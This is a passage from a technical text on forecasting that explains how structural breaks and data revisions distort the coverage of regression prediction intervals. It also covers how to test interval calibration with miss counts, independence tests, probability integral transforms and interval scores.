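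With quarterly data, ten observations take two and a half years and fifty take twelve and a half. A larger shift lowers coverage more at first, but coverage returns to 95% sooner because the larger shift inflates the residual variance more. Recovery takes about 64 observations after a shift of three standard deviations and about 96 after a shift of one.

A longer history slows the recovery. The bias and the width depend only on the share of new observations in the sample, so twice as much old data means twice as long a wait. With the 207 quarters of the growth regression, and again an intercept-only model, coverage ten quarters after a three-standard-deviation shift would be 29% instead of 44%, and it would take about 33 years to regain 95%. (Rolling windows and forgetting factors shorten the wait, at a cost that a later section examines.)

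Coverage recovers differently after a change in the variance. If the standard deviation doubles, the residual variance is $(n+4m)/(n+m)$, a weighted average of the old variance, 1, and the new one, 4. It is always below 4, so coverage rises toward 95% but never exceeds it. After 100 new observations, coverage is still only 88%. If the standard deviation halves instead, the interval is still 58% wider than necessary after 100 new observations and covers 99.8% of outcomes.

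The same arithmetic applies to a temporary slump. Suppose the mean falls by three standard deviations for four quarters and then returns to its old value. With 100 earlier observations, the forecaster should expect about three misses in the four quarters. Afterwards the estimated mean is only 0.12 standard deviations too low, but the four bad quarters have raised $s$ by 15%. Intervals then cover 97.5% of outcomes, and 25 years later they would still cover 96.6%.

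### Why coverage overshoots

After a mean shift, $s^2$ is too large because it includes the gap between the old and new means as well as the ordinary quarterly variation. The extra variance is greatest when half the observations come from after the break, which in the example is at $m = 100$. The half-width is then 3.53 standard deviations, 80% more than the 1.96 that a correctly centred interval would need.

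At that point the forecast is still 1.5 standard deviations too low, so the upper limit is 2.03 standard deviations above the new mean and the lower limit is 5.03 below it. Outcomes exceed the upper limit 2.1% of the time, close to the intended 2.5%, and almost never fall below the lower limit, which gives coverage of 98%. A forecaster who only counts misses would conclude that the interval is only slightly too wide, but it is far too wide and badly off-centre.

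For very large shifts the transition is abrupt. Let $p$ be the share of new observations. If $\delta$ is large, the ordinary shocks hardly matter, the bias is $\delta(1-p)$ and the half-width is about $1.96\,\delta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The new mean is inside the interval when the half-width exceeds the bias, which simplifies to

$$p > \frac{1}{1+1.96^2} = 0.21 .$$

The threshold does not depend on the size of the shift. With 100 old observations, it is reached after 26 new ones. For a shift of ten standard deviations, coverage is about 0.1% after ten new observations, 59% after 26 and 97% after 40. For an 80% interval, the multiplier is 1.28 instead of 1.96, and the threshold rises to 38% of the sample, or 61 new observations. On the same day, the same regression can therefore produce a 95% interval that covers too often and an 80% interval that almost never covers.

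Low coverage early and high coverage late tend to cancel in an average. Adding up the coverage of successive forecasts after the three-standard-deviation shift gives the following record:

| Forecasts since the break | Expected misses so far | Average coverage since the break |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.2 | 28% |
| 50 | 17 | 66% |
| 100 | 19 | 81% |
| 200 | 20 | 90% |
| 440 | 22 | 95% |

By 440 forecasts after the break, average coverage is exactly 95%. Yet 17 of the 22 misses came in the first 50 forecasts, and every interval for decades has been too wide. Including forecasts from before the break, when coverage was 95%, raises the average in the meantime but doesn't change the date when it returns to 95%. With 100 earlier forecasts, for example, the average over the whole record is 88% at 100 forecasts after the break.

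### When a slope changes

A slope change of $\Delta\beta$ puts the next forecast off by $\Delta\beta$ times the predictor's distance from its mean, $z-\kappa$, so the coverage formula for a mean shift applies with

$$\delta = \frac{\Delta\beta\,(z-\kappa)}{\sigma}.$$

The invented regression of growth on building permits now has 100 quarters of data. Permits still have a standard deviation of 2, and $\sigma$ is still 2. The slope changes from 0.5 to 1.

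| Permits, relative to average | Error in the forecast | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95% |
| −2 | 1 point too high | 92% |
| −4 | 2 points too high | 83% |
| −6 | 3 points too high | 68% |

If permits are normally distributed, average coverage is 92%, and most of the shortfall from 95% occurs in quarters when permits are far from average. When permits are at −4, the coefficient term widens the interval by only about 2.5%, because it is calculated as if the slope were constant.

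The predictor also affects how quickly the estimated slope approaches its new value. Least squares weights each quarter's evidence about the slope by the square of the predictor's distance from its mean. Over the 100 old quarters, these squares sum to 400. Ten quarters with permits within half a unit of average add at most 2.5, so the estimated slope moves at most 0.6% of the way to its new value. A single quarter with permits at −4 adds 16 and moves the estimate about 4% of the way.

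So a slope can change during a calm period without visibly affecting the estimates or the misses for years. The intervals fail at the next housing slump, when the regression still has almost exactly its old slope. Anyone watching the misses would date the break to the slump.

### Why location shifts do the most damage

Clements and Hendry base their general account of forecast failure on the difference between location shifts, which bias forecasts, and slope changes, which on average do not. They identify seven sources of forecast error and ask whether each one makes the average error nonzero.

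A location shift biases the forecasts because the outcomes move and the forecasts do not. A past shift that the equation fails to model also biases them. Forecasts from an expanding window stay biased for as long as the sample mixes two means, which is why the bias in the recovery table lasts so long. Choosing the wrong number of lags for a mean-zero process doesn't bias the forecasts. Clements and Hendry conclude that unanticipated location shifts are "the key culprit" when forecasts fail badly.

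An interval's coverage depends on whether an imperfection in the model was already present when the forecaster measured the residuals. Suppose growth depends partly on oil prices, which the forecaster leaves out of the equation. In ordinary times, their effect on growth averages zero and has a variance of 1, on top of a shock variance of 4. The residual variance is then 5, and the 95% interval has a half-width of 4.4 points, compared with 3.9 if the equation included oil prices. The wider interval still covers 95% of outcomes on average, because the residuals already include the effect of the omission.

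A coefficient change after estimation adds a similar amount of variance, but the residuals do not yet include it. In the permits example, the change also raises the error variance from 4 to 5, but the half-width stays at 3.9 points, so average coverage falls to 92%.

Omitting oil prices does become dangerous if their average level shifts. After a permanent move to a level that lowers growth by 2 points, the equation without oil prices has a location shift, and the coverage of its next interval falls to about 85%. An equation that included them with the right coefficient would have forecast the fall in growth. Clements and Hendry mention that forecasts can fail systematically when the mean of an omitted variable shifts.

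Coefficient changes can still bias forecasts for long periods. The errors average zero only over a period in which the predictor spends time on both sides of its mean, and economic predictors often stay on one side for years. If permits remain at −4 for eight quarters after the slope changes, all eight forecasts will be 2 points too high on average, just as they would be after a 2-point fall in mean growth. Clements and Hendry say that such breaks "may or may not cause forecast bias", and give the mean-zero process as a case in which they do not. They add that coefficient changes can be hard to detect and need not noticeably affect forecast accuracy, but may still mislead a policymaker who relies on the old coefficient to judge a policy's effect.

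### Regressions that include the last outcome

The growth regression uses last quarter's growth as a predictor, which changes how it responds to a location shift. After growth falls, the lower figure pulls the next forecast down even if the coefficients stay the same.

Suppose mean growth suddenly drops by 4 points, and the coefficient on last quarter's growth is 0.3. The first forecast is 4 points too high, which is two standard deviations, and coverage is 48%. For the second forecast, last quarter's growth is 4 points lower, so the forecast falls by 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points. The remaining error is 2.8 points, or 1.4 standard deviations, and coverage is 71%. If the forecaster stopped re-estimating, coverage would stay at about 71% indefinitely, because the rest of the forecast would still be based on the old mean.

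With a coefficient of 0.9 on the last outcome, the remaining error would be 0.4 points, and coverage would be almost 95% from the second forecast on. Forecasts adjust faster to a shift in the mean when this coefficient is larger.

This matters for interpreting Pesaran and Timmermann's (2003) *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*, which examines autoregressions, or regressions of a variable on its own past values. Its results seem at first to contradict the argument about location shifts.

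They proved that an autoregression's forecasts remain unbiased after a change in its slopes or in the variance of its shocks, even when the estimation sample mixes old and new data. The proof requires that the mean be unchanged, the shocks be symmetrically distributed, and the relevant averages exist. If every shock, past and future, had the opposite sign, the estimated slopes would be the same, because they depend on products of pairs of deviations from the mean, but the forecast error would change sign. With symmetric shocks, both histories are equally likely, so positive and negative errors cancel on average. If the mean shifts, the argument fails because reversing the shocks does not reverse the shift.

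Pesaran and Timmermann then simulated 50,000 series for each of several kinds of break. The table shows the root mean squared forecast error in three of their experiments. The shocks have a standard deviation of 1, so a forecaster who knew the true parameters would score 1.

| Experiment | 100 old and 10 new observations | 100 old and 50 new | 10 new only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 1.011 | 1.008 | 1.149 |
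| Slope rises from 0.3 to 0.9 | 1.303 | 1.103 | 1.129 |
| Mean rises from 1 to 2 | 1.017 | 1.010 | 1.152 |

The slope change raises the typical error by about 30%, while a mean shift of one standard deviation of the shocks has almost no effect. Pesaran and Timmermann conclude that an expanding window is hard to beat after mean shifts of this size.

But their mean shift has very little effect on the next forecast. Because the slope is 0.9, a rise in the mean from 1 to 2 moves the intercept only from 0.1 to 0.2. The next forecast from the old equation is therefore too low by a tenth of a standard deviation, and a 95% interval would cover 94.9% of outcomes. The mean would have to shift by thirty standard deviations to produce the initial bias of three in the recovery table. The slope change, however, is large. It also more than doubles the standard deviation of the series, from about 1.0 to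 2.3, so the predictor is often far from its mean when the forecaster applies the wrong slope.

Pesaran and Timmermann's results give only a rough estimate of coverage, because they did not study intervals. If the errors were normal and the interval kept its old width, a root mean squared error of 1.303 would mean coverage of about 87%. The shortfall would again vary between forecasts. With 100 observations from before the break and 10 from after it, when the last outcome was one shock standard deviation above the mean, the next forecast was too low by 0.50 on average, compared with 0.04 without a break. This bias is proportional to the last outcome's distance from the mean, so after an outcome three standard deviations above the mean, the bias would be 1.5 and coverage about 68%.

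In another of their experiments, the shocks' standard deviation rises from 0.5 to 2. With 100 old and 10 new observations, the root mean squared error is 2.043, barely above the unavoidable 2, so the point forecasts are nearly as good as they could be. But the residual variance in the mixed sample would be about (100 × 0.25 + 10 × 4)/110 = 0.59. A 95% interval based on it would have a half-width of 1.5 and cover only about 54% of outcomes.

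### A jump of ten standard deviations

The overshoot does appear when *Foundation or Formula?* simulates one of its nine artificial processes. The series fluctuates with a standard deviation of 2 around a slowly drifting level, which jumps by 20, or ten standard deviations, 70% of the way through the sample. Various methods then forecast the 12 observations after the sample, for 200 series at each of four sample lengths from 24 to 200.

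The classical methods included automatic versions of exponential smoothing and of ARIMA, a family of models that extends autoregressions and can forecast changes instead of levels. Their nominal 80% intervals covered 96.6% to 99.9% of outcomes, depending on the method and the sample length. This excess coverage was specific to the jump; averaged over sample lengths, automatic ARIMA covered 98.6% of outcomes on this process and 71% to 84% on each of the other eight.

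The study attributes the excess to the break's effect on the estimated variance. These methods can move their forecasts to the new level within a few observations, so little of the bias remains. But the jump leaves one or more very large residuals in the sample. In a sample of 24, a single residual of ten standard deviations adds 100/24, or about 4.2, to the average squared residual, which more than doubles the estimated standard deviation.

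TimesFM-3, the large pretrained model that the study set out to evaluate, came much closer to the nominal level, with 80% intervals that covered between 82.8% and 88.9% of outcomes. These intervals were about half as wide as the classical ones. Their widths ranged from 3.0 to 5.1 times the typical change from one observation to the next, compared with 4.8 to 10.4 times for the classical intervals.

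The improvement came mainly from the width of the intervals. At 200 observations, the average scaled error of TimesFM-3's point forecasts was 0.84, within the classical methods' range of 0.83 to 0.93. On the interval score, which penalises both width and misses so that lower is better, TimesFM-3 averaged 4.6 and the classical methods 7.1 to 9.4. The experiment cannot show how TimesFM-3 avoids treating the jump as ordinary variation, because the model's 330 million parameters have no individual interpretation. Its training data included artificial series with level shifts, so this kind of break may not have been new to it.

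The simulation confirms that a past break can leave intervals much too wide, but its classical methods differ from a regression with a fixed mean and an expanding window. For such a regression, when 30% of the observations come from after the jump, the formulas above give a bias of seven standard deviations and a residual standard deviation of 4.7. An 80% interval would have a half-width of 6.0 and cover about 16% of outcomes, while a 95% interval would have a half-width of 9.2 and cover about 99%. The 30% share is above the 21% threshold for the 95% interval but below the 38% threshold for the 80% interval.

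### Shifts that take several quarters

All these calculations assume that the parameter changes in a single quarter. If a three-standard-deviation shift instead arrives in equal steps over ten quarters, and the estimates barely move in that time, coverage declines from 94% in the first quarter to 78% in the fourth, 56% in the sixth and 15% in the tenth. Because coverage falls slowly at first, the first few misses look like chance.

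Prediction intervals can still cover too few outcomes when a model includes a break but assumes that it happens at once. *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* (2026) tested this with repeated forecasts of shares that sum to one, made in four regions during a gradual break. Nominal 80% intervals from a model without the break covered 53.6% of outcomes. A model that applied the full shift from the first observation after the break raised coverage to only 66.1%, because its forecasts shifted faster than the data and its intervals did not allow for an incomplete transition. A third model let the shift follow an S-shaped path and included uncertainty about that path in its intervals, which covered 79.6%.

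## Testing whether the intervals are calibrated

Prediction intervals are calibrated if outcomes fall inside them as often as the stated probability implies. To test this, the forecaster reconstructs the intervals that the regression would have produced at past dates, compares them with the outcomes, and checks whether misses are too frequent, too rare, clustered or predictable.

### Replaying the forecasts

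With 207 quarters of data, a forecaster could fit the growth regression to the first 107 and then forecast and update one quarter at a time. This gives 100 forecasts, and calibrated 95% intervals would miss five outcomes on average. Starting earlier would give more forecasts, but the first ones would use poorly estimated coefficients.

The forecaster may use only what was known at each forecast date, both to estimate the coefficients and to choose the predictors, the number of lags and the forgetting factor. Someone who picks housing permits as a predictor today remembers what happened to housing in 2008, and re-estimating the coefficients at each date does not remove that knowledge from the test. If the forecaster cannot reproduce a choice at each past date with a mechanical rule, only the forecasts issued after the choice are free of hindsight.

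The rule applies to the data too, because statistical offices revise growth figures for years, and today's figure for an old quarter is often not the one a forecaster saw at the time. Clements (2017), in *Assessing macro uncertainty in real-time when data are subject to revision*, distinguishes a pseudo out-of-sample test, which cuts off today's figures at each forecast date, from a real-time test, which uses the data vintage available at that date. Only the real-time test reproduces the information the forecaster had, though the pseudo test can show how well a model fits the revised data.

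### How data revisions distort coverage

Revisions can make a 95% interval too wide or too narrow even if the model is right and the sample is enormous. Clements, building on earlier work with Galvão, shows why with a simple model. True growth depends on the previous quarter's growth with coefficient $\alpha$, plus two shocks:

$$y_t = \alpha y_{t-1} + \eta_t + v_t, \qquad \text{first estimate of } y_t = y_t - v_t + \varepsilon_t .$$

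The term $v_t$ is news, a part of growth that the first estimate leaves out and the revision adds. The term $\varepsilon_t$ is noise, a measurement error in the first estimate that the revision removes.

A forecaster who fits the regression to the latest vintage uses mostly revised figures, so the residual variance is $\sigma_\eta^2 + \sigma_v^2$. But the next figure to be published is a first estimate, and so is the latest figure that goes into the forecast. The variance of the forecast error is then

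$$\sigma_\eta^2 + \alpha^2\sigma_v^2 \ \text{ with news only}, \qquad \sigma_\eta^2 + (1+\alpha^2)\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2 \ \text{ with noise only}.$$

The interval is too wide when revisions are news, because first estimates then vary less than the revised figures in the sample, and too narrow when revisions are noise. The table gives the resulting coverage when $\alpha$ is 0.3, the residual variance is 4 and the revision variance is 1.

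| Type of revision | Coverage of the first estimate | Coverage of the final figure |
|---|---|---|
| News | 97% | 95% |
| Noise | 92% | 95% |

The forecaster therefore has to decide in advance which published figure counts as the outcome. In this example, using the final figure gives almost the right coverage. The only remaining distortion comes from the unrevised figure that enters the forecast, and it is small because $\alpha$ is small. If $\alpha$ were near 1, the distortion would be larger.

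As a remedy, Clements estimated the regression on data of the same maturity as those used in the forecast, pairing the first estimate for each past quarter with the figures available just before it appeared. He compared this with the usual method for 25 US economic variables, using 50%, 75% and 90% intervals issued each quarter from 1996 to 2011. Matching the maturities brought coverage of the first estimates closer to the nominal level for 20 of the variables with the 50% intervals, 21 with the 75% intervals and 18 with the 90% intervals. As predicted, the usual method covered more outcomes than the matched method for nearly all of the nine variables whose revisions were news, and fewer for nearly all of the seven whose revisions were noise.

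The point forecasts hardly changed, so the improvement came mainly from a better estimate of the error variance. The two methods did about equally well on fully revised figures, although the matched version in that comparison targeted the third estimate, not the final one. Matching also needs an archive of old vintages, which here had to reach back 12 years before the first forecast.

### Counting the misses

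If every interval has a 5% chance of missing and the misses are independent, the number of misses in $n$ forecasts follows a binomial distribution with mean $0.05n$. In 40 forecasts, or ten years of quarterly data, two misses are expected. The probabilities are:

| Misses in 40 forecasts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 12.9% | 27.1% | 27.8% | 18.5% | 9.0% | 4.8% |

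Even if the intervals are calibrated and misses are independent, about one in 20 records of 40 forecasts will have five or more misses, or empirical coverage of 87.5% or less. The standard error of empirical coverage over $n$ forecasts is $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95/n}$, which is 3.4 percentage points for 40 forecasts and 2.2 for 100.

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, gave the standard test of whether the overall share of misses is right, known as the test of unconditional coverage. It compares how probable the record is under two miss rates. A particular sequence with $x$ misses in $n$ forecasts has probability $p^x(1-p)^{n-x}$ if each forecast misses with probability $p$. This is largest when $p$ equals the observed share $\hat p = x/n$. Twice the logarithm of the ratio between that maximum and the probability at 5% is

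$$LR_{uc} = 2\left[x\ln\frac{\hat p}{0.05} + (n-x)\ln\frac{1-\hat p}{0.95}\right].$$

If the intervals are calibrated and the record is long, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time.

For 10 misses in 100 forecasts, $\hat p$ is 0.1 and the statistic is 2 × (10 ln 2 + 90 ln 0.947) = 2 × (6.93 − 4.87) = 4.1. The test narrowly rejects 95% coverage. Nine misses would give 2.8, which is not significant.

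With 40 forecasts, the chi-squared approximation is poor. A record with no misses gives a test statistic of 4.1, so the test rejects it, although calibrated intervals produce such a record 13% of the time. A record with five misses passes, with a statistic of only 3.4. The test would reject calibrated intervals in 14% of 40-forecast records instead of the intended 5%. The binomial table avoids this problem and is just as quick to use.

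Passing a calibration test is weak evidence of calibration when there are few forecasts. If the true coverage is 90%, misses are twice as common as they should be, but the chance of seeing at least five misses in 40 forecasts is 37%. With 100 forecasts and the same true coverage, the Kupiec test has a 55% chance of rejecting 95% coverage.

The calculation also assumes that calibrated intervals cover exactly 95%, but intervals from estimated parameters do so only on average across samples. The problem is greatest when the regression is estimated once and never updated. With 40 quarters and six coefficients, the estimated standard deviation of the shocks can easily be 12% too low. Every later interval then covers about 93%, and a test on a long enough record will reject 95% coverage even though the model is right and the process has not changed. Updating reduces this shared error as the sample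 grows.

### Whether misses cluster

The count ignores the order of the misses. Christoffersen therefore added a test of independence, which asks whether a miss is more likely after a miss than after a hit. The forecaster sorts each pair of consecutive forecasts into one of four cells. For example, if 100 forecasts contain five misses in one unbroken run somewhere in the middle, the 99 pairs are:

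| | Next forecast hits | Next forecast misses |
|---|---|---|
| After a hit | 93 | 1 |
| After a miss | 1 | 4 |

The estimated probability of a miss is 1/94 after a hit and 4/5 after a miss. If misses were independent, one probability would serve for both rows, and its estimate would be 5/99. The log-likelihood with two probabilities is

$$93\ln\tfrac{93}{94} + \ln\tfrac{1}{94} + \ln\tfrac{1}{5} + 4\ln\tfrac{4}{5} = -8.04,$$

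and with a single probability it is

$$94\ln\tfrac{94}{99} + 5\ln\tfrac{5}{99} = -19.80.$$

The independence statistic is twice the difference, or 23.5, far above the critical value of 3.84, even though coverage is exactly 95% and the unconditional statistic is zero.

The two 60-quarter records in the first section also have identical coverage. The independence statistic is 0.3 for record A, whose three misses are scattered, and 9.9 for record B, whose three misses are consecutive. Three misses placed at random in 60 quarters would be consecutive in only about one in 590 records.

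Christoffersen's joint test of conditional coverage adds the two statistics and compares the sum with 5.99, the 5% critical value for two degrees of freedom. It can miss a fault that the simple count detects. If the 10 misses in 100 forecasts include exactly one adjacent pair, the independence statistic is almost zero, because 10% of misses are followed by another miss, about the same as the overall miss rate. The sum stays at 4.1, so the intervals pass the joint test. Reporting both statistics separately is better.

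The independence test checks only for dependence between consecutive periods. If five misses alternate with hits over nine quarters and the other 91 forecasts are hits, the statistic is 0.5, although coverage in those nine quarters is 44%. *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, a paper on banks' loss forecasts, proposes a test based on the time between misses. If misses are independent and occur at a rate of 5%, the average gap between them is 20 quarters, and the chance of a miss does not depend on how long ago the last one occurred. Clustered misses produce too many short gaps and too many long ones.

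Both kinds of test need more misses than a quarterly record usually provides. Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, simulated 250 daily returns whose variance changed over time and tested several forecasts of the limit that returns should fall below 1% of the time. Correct forecasts would miss 2.5 times on average, the same as 50 calibrated quarterly 95% intervals. The table shows how often tests with a 5% false alarm rate rejected each faulty model.

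| How the forecaster modelled the variance | Rejected by the count | Rejected by the joint test |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, and a third too low | 52% | 56% |
| Constant, and right on average | 21% | 25% |
| Weighted average of past squared returns, forgetting factor 0.94 | 5% | 7% |

The second row most closely resembles a regression whose intervals have the right average width but do not adjust to changes in volatility. Even the joint test failed to detect this fault three times out of four. The low rejection rates in the last row are less worrying, because the weighted average followed the true variance closely.

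Forecasts for more than one quarter ahead produce clusters of misses even when they are calibrated. If the forecaster issues an interval each quarter for growth over the next four quarters, a single collapse affects four consecutive outcomes and can cause four misses. *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues, 2018) states that hits from calibrated forecasts $h$ periods ahead may be dependent up to $h-1$ periods apart, but no further. The independence test on consecutive forecasts would wrongly reject such intervals. Clustering also makes the simple count less precise. If misses always came in blocks of four, the standard error of coverage in 100 forecasts would be 4.4 percentage points instead of 2.2. One solution is to test every fourth forecast, which leaves 25 forecasts and about one expected miss.

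### Separate tails and rolling plots

A 95% interval from the standard formula should miss 2.5% of the time on each side. The total miss rate can be close to 5% even when most misses are on one side, so it is useful to count each side separately. Six misses in 100 forecasts are unremarkable, but if all six outcomes were below the lower limit, the forecasts were probably too high. If misses were equally likely on each side, all six would fall on the same side only about 3% of the time. Separate counts also help after a location shift, when an interval can be far too wide and still badly off-centre.

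The test should also track when the misses occur. A common plot shows empirical coverage over a moving window, such as the latest 40 forecasts. It shows gradual deterioration well but can hide a short failure. If coverage falls to 50% for five quarters, the window contains about two more misses than expected, and the plotted line drops by less than 6 points, which is under two standard errors. A shorter window responds more strongly but also fluctuates more by chance.

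A test of the worst stretch in such a plot should account for the other stretches the reader could have picked. A record of 200 quarters contains five separate blocks of 40. Even with calibrated intervals, the chance that at least one block has five or more misses is 22%, and including the windows that overlap these blocks raises it further. A fair test compares the lowest point of the line with the lowest points in simulated records where each quarter has an independent 5% chance of a miss.

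Dividing a record into periods can still uncover errors that offset one another over the full record. *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management* (Gordy and McNeil, 2018) cites a study by O'Brien and Szerszen of loss forecasts at five large US banks from 2001 to 2014. Tests rejected the forecasts of all five banks as too cautious before and after the financial crisis, and as not cautious enough during it. Each calm period had at least 1,000 trading days per bank, and it would take 250 years to collect that many observations from quarterly forecasts.

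### Predicting the misses

If the intervals have correct conditional coverage, nothing known at the forecast date can predict a miss. The forecaster can test this directly by regressing the misses on such information. With $Z_t$ again 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, the regression is

$$Z_t - 0.05 = a + c'w_{t-1} + u_t ,$$

where $w_{t-1}$ might contain the previous quarter's miss, the number of misses in the past year, the size of the latest forecast error or a yield spread. Calibration requires $a$ and every element of $c$ to be zero. Including the number of misses in the past year would help to detect the alternating cluster that the independence test overlooked.

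Suppose the only predictor is whether short-term interest rates were above long-term rates when the forecaster issued the interval, which was true in 20 of 100 quarters. Four of those 20 intervals missed, compared with two of the other 80. Overall coverage is 94%, and the unconditional statistic is only 0.2. But coverage was 80% in the 20 quarters and 97.5% in the other 80, so the estimated coefficient on the interest rate indicator is 0.175. If six misses were spread at random over the 100 quarters, at least four would be among those 20 only 1.4% of the time.

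That 1.4% is valid only if the forecaster chose the indicator before looking at the misses. Someone who tries 50 independent indicators has about an even chance of finding at least one that looks this good by luck. Five or six misses are also too few to estimate more than one or two coefficients reliably.

Comparing coverage in recessions and expansions can be misleading, because low growth both helps classify a quarter as a recession and causes misses. Suppose growth is normally distributed with a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the forecaster knows this and issues perfect intervals. Growth is negative in 6.7% of quarters and below the lower limit in 2.5%. Coverage in the quarters with negative growth is therefore only 63%, although every interval had 95% conditional coverage.

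Official recession dates depend on more than one quarter's growth, so the bias is smaller than in this example, but it has the same sign. The group that dates US recessions also announces them months after they begin. A forecaster can test whether the intervals fail in bad times by grouping quarters by something observable in advance, such as the yield spread or the latest growth figure. To use the official dates, the forecaster should simulate calibrated forecasts, pick out recessions in the simulated data by the same rule, and use the coverage in those recessions as the benchmark for actual coverage. Whether 70% coverage in recessions is evidence against the intervals depends on that benchmark.

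### Testing the whole distribution

A hit or a miss discards most of the information in an outcome. Growth just inside the limit counts the same as growth equal to the forecast. The probability integral transform keeps the rest. It is the probability that the forecast distribution gave to an outcome at or below the one that occurred:

$$U_t = F_t(y_t),$$

where $F_t$ is the cumulative distribution issued for quarter $t$. In the hand-worked regression on building permits, the forecast was 0, the standard deviation of the forecast error was 2.24 and growth came in at −5%. The t distribution with 18 degrees of freedom gives $U_t$ = 0.02, so the outcome was at the 2nd percentile of the forecast distribution. A 95% interval with equal tails misses when $U_t$ is below 0.025 or above 0.975.

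If the forecast distributions are right, the values of $U_t$ are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the histogram of $U_t$ is high at both ends, the distributions are too narrow, and if it is high in the middle, they are too wide. A sloping histogram means that the forecasts are biased.

The autocorrelation of $U_t$ can miss changes in volatility because large positive and negative errors cancel out. Gordy and McNeil recommend using the autocorrelation of $|2U_t-1|$, which is near 1 for an outcome in either tail and near 0 for one in the middle. When the intervals respond too slowly to volatility, extreme values of $U_t$ tend to cluster.

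The usual formal test, which Berkowitz proposed in 2001, converts each $U_t$ into the corresponding normal value $z_t = \Phi^{-1}(U_t)$. With correct forecasts, the $z_t$ are independent standard normal variables. The test fits

$$z_t - \mu = \rho\,(z_{t-1}-\mu) + e_t, \qquad e_t \sim N(0,\sigma^2),$$

and uses a likelihood ratio to check whether $\mu = 0$, $\rho = 0$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$ together. A nonzero $\mu$ indicates bias, a nonzero $\rho$ indicates errors that persist, and a $\sigma^2$ above 1 indicates intervals that are too narrow. Without the persistence term, the statistic simplifies to

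$$LR = n\left(\hat\mu^2 + \hat\sigma^2 - 1 - \ln\hat\sigma^2\right),$$

with a 5% critical value of 5.99.

The extra information can reveal miscalibration that a count of misses does not. Suppose 40 forecasts are unbiased but have errors 30% larger than the regression implied. The 95% intervals then have 87% coverage, so about five misses are expected. With five misses, the unconditional statistic is 3.4, which is too small to reject correct coverage. If the sample variance of $z_t$ matches its true value of 1.69, the statistic based on all 40 errors is 40 × (0.69 − 0.52) = 6.6, which is large enough to reject calibration.

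*Backtesting Value-at-Risk* likewise reports that Berkowitz-type tests do better in realistic small samples than tests based only on hits and misses. But they need the forecast distribution, which outsiders who see only the published limits don't have. According to Gordy and McNeil, US banks had to report only the misses of their 99% loss limits to regulators before 2013, but since then have had to report the transform for every trading day.

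The test can also reject for reasons that hardly matter to a 95% interval, such as a wrong shape near the centre. Gordy and McNeil develop a family of tests that let the user choose how much weight to give each part of the distribution. For a 95% interval, the user could put most of the weight around the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles. The test is also limited because the equation for $z_t$ allows only one simple form of dependence. *A Likelihood Ratio and Markov Chain-Based Method to Evaluate Density Forecasting* (2019) offers an alternative that does not require the user to specify an equation for the dynamics.

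### Scoring the intervals

Calibration alone doesn't make an interval useful, since a very wide interval in some quarters can make up for a very narrow one in others. The interval score combines width and misses in a single number. For a 95% interval from $l$ to $u$ it is

$$S = (u-l) + 40 \times (\text{distance by which the outcome misses the interval}),$$

and lower is better. The factor of 40 is 2 divided by the nominal miss rate of 0.05.

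The example compares the growth interval from −2.6% to 5.2% with a wider one from −3.7% to 6.3%. If growth is 1%, both contain it, and their scores are their widths, 7.8 and 10. If growth is −4%, the narrow interval misses by 1.4 points and scores 7.8 + 40 × 1.4 = 63.8, while the wide one misses by 0.3 points and scores 10 + 40 × 0.3 = 22. The average score over 20 quarters depends on how many have growth of −4%, assuming both intervals contain growth in the rest.

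| Quarters with growth of −4%, out of 20 | Average score, narrow interval | Average score, wide interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| 2 | 13.4 | 11.2 |

The tie in the second row shows how the factor of 40 works. The wide interval extends 1.1 points further on each side, which adds 2.2 to the score in every quarter and 44 over 20 quarters. It also reduces one miss by 1.1 points, which lowers the penalty by 40 × 1.1 = 44. Extra width improves the score only if outcomes fall beyond the limits more than once in 20 quarters, so a forecaster who wants the lowest expected score should set the limits at the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles.

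An average score of 10.6 may be excellent for a volatile series and terrible for a calm one, so the score is useful only for comparing methods on the same outcomes. One extreme quarter can also determine which method scores better. Growth of −30% would give the narrow interval a score of about 1,100, or 141 times the width of an ordinary interval. The forecaster should therefore report the average score with and without such a quarter, along with the coverage and the average width.

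Askanazi and colleagues object to ranking interval forecasts at all when the user knows only their nominal coverage. A 75% interval might leave out 12.5% on each side or all 25% on one side, and both are legitimate. In their example, the outcome follows a skewed distribution between 0 and 1 that is densest near 0. One forecaster issues the shortest interval with 75% coverage, which runs from 0 to 0.13. Another aims for equal tails but gets both limits wrong, and the resulting interval has a length of 0.19 and 70% coverage. The second interval is longer and covers too little, but its expected score is better, at 0.26 compared with 0.29 for the first. This is because the expected score is lowest when the limits are the 12.5% and 87.5% quantiles, which the first forecaster was not trying to estimate.

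Askanazi and colleagues look for a measure that the shortest correctly calibrated interval would always minimise and that a user could compute without knowing the true distribution. None of the popular candidates meets both conditions in general, and some fail badly. One combines a penalty proportional to the interval's length with a fixed reward if the interval contains the outcome. If the variance is high enough, the penalty for a correctly calibrated interval exceeds the reward, and the best choice is an interval of zero length. The conventional advice to choose the shortest calibrated interval doesn't help either, since in practice every candidate may be somewhat miscalibrated. They conclude that forecasters might do better to publish whole distributions, for which good scores exist.

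The objection is weaker for the intervals considered here. The standard regression interval has equal tails by construction, and with symmetric shocks it is also the shortest interval with its coverage. A forecaster who states that the limits are the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles has given the user the information needed to use the score. The objection matters more when someone compares published intervals from several institutions without knowing how each divides the 5% between the tails.

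### The Giacomini–Rossi breakdown test

The width of a regression interval depends on past residuals, so another way to test it is to ask whether forecast errors are larger than those residuals. Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, define a surprise loss for each forecast. With squared errors, it is

$$SL_t = e_t^2 - (\text{average squared residual in the sample used for the forecast}).$$

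If the regression forecasts as well as it fits, the average surprise over $n$ forecasts should be close to zero. The test statistic is

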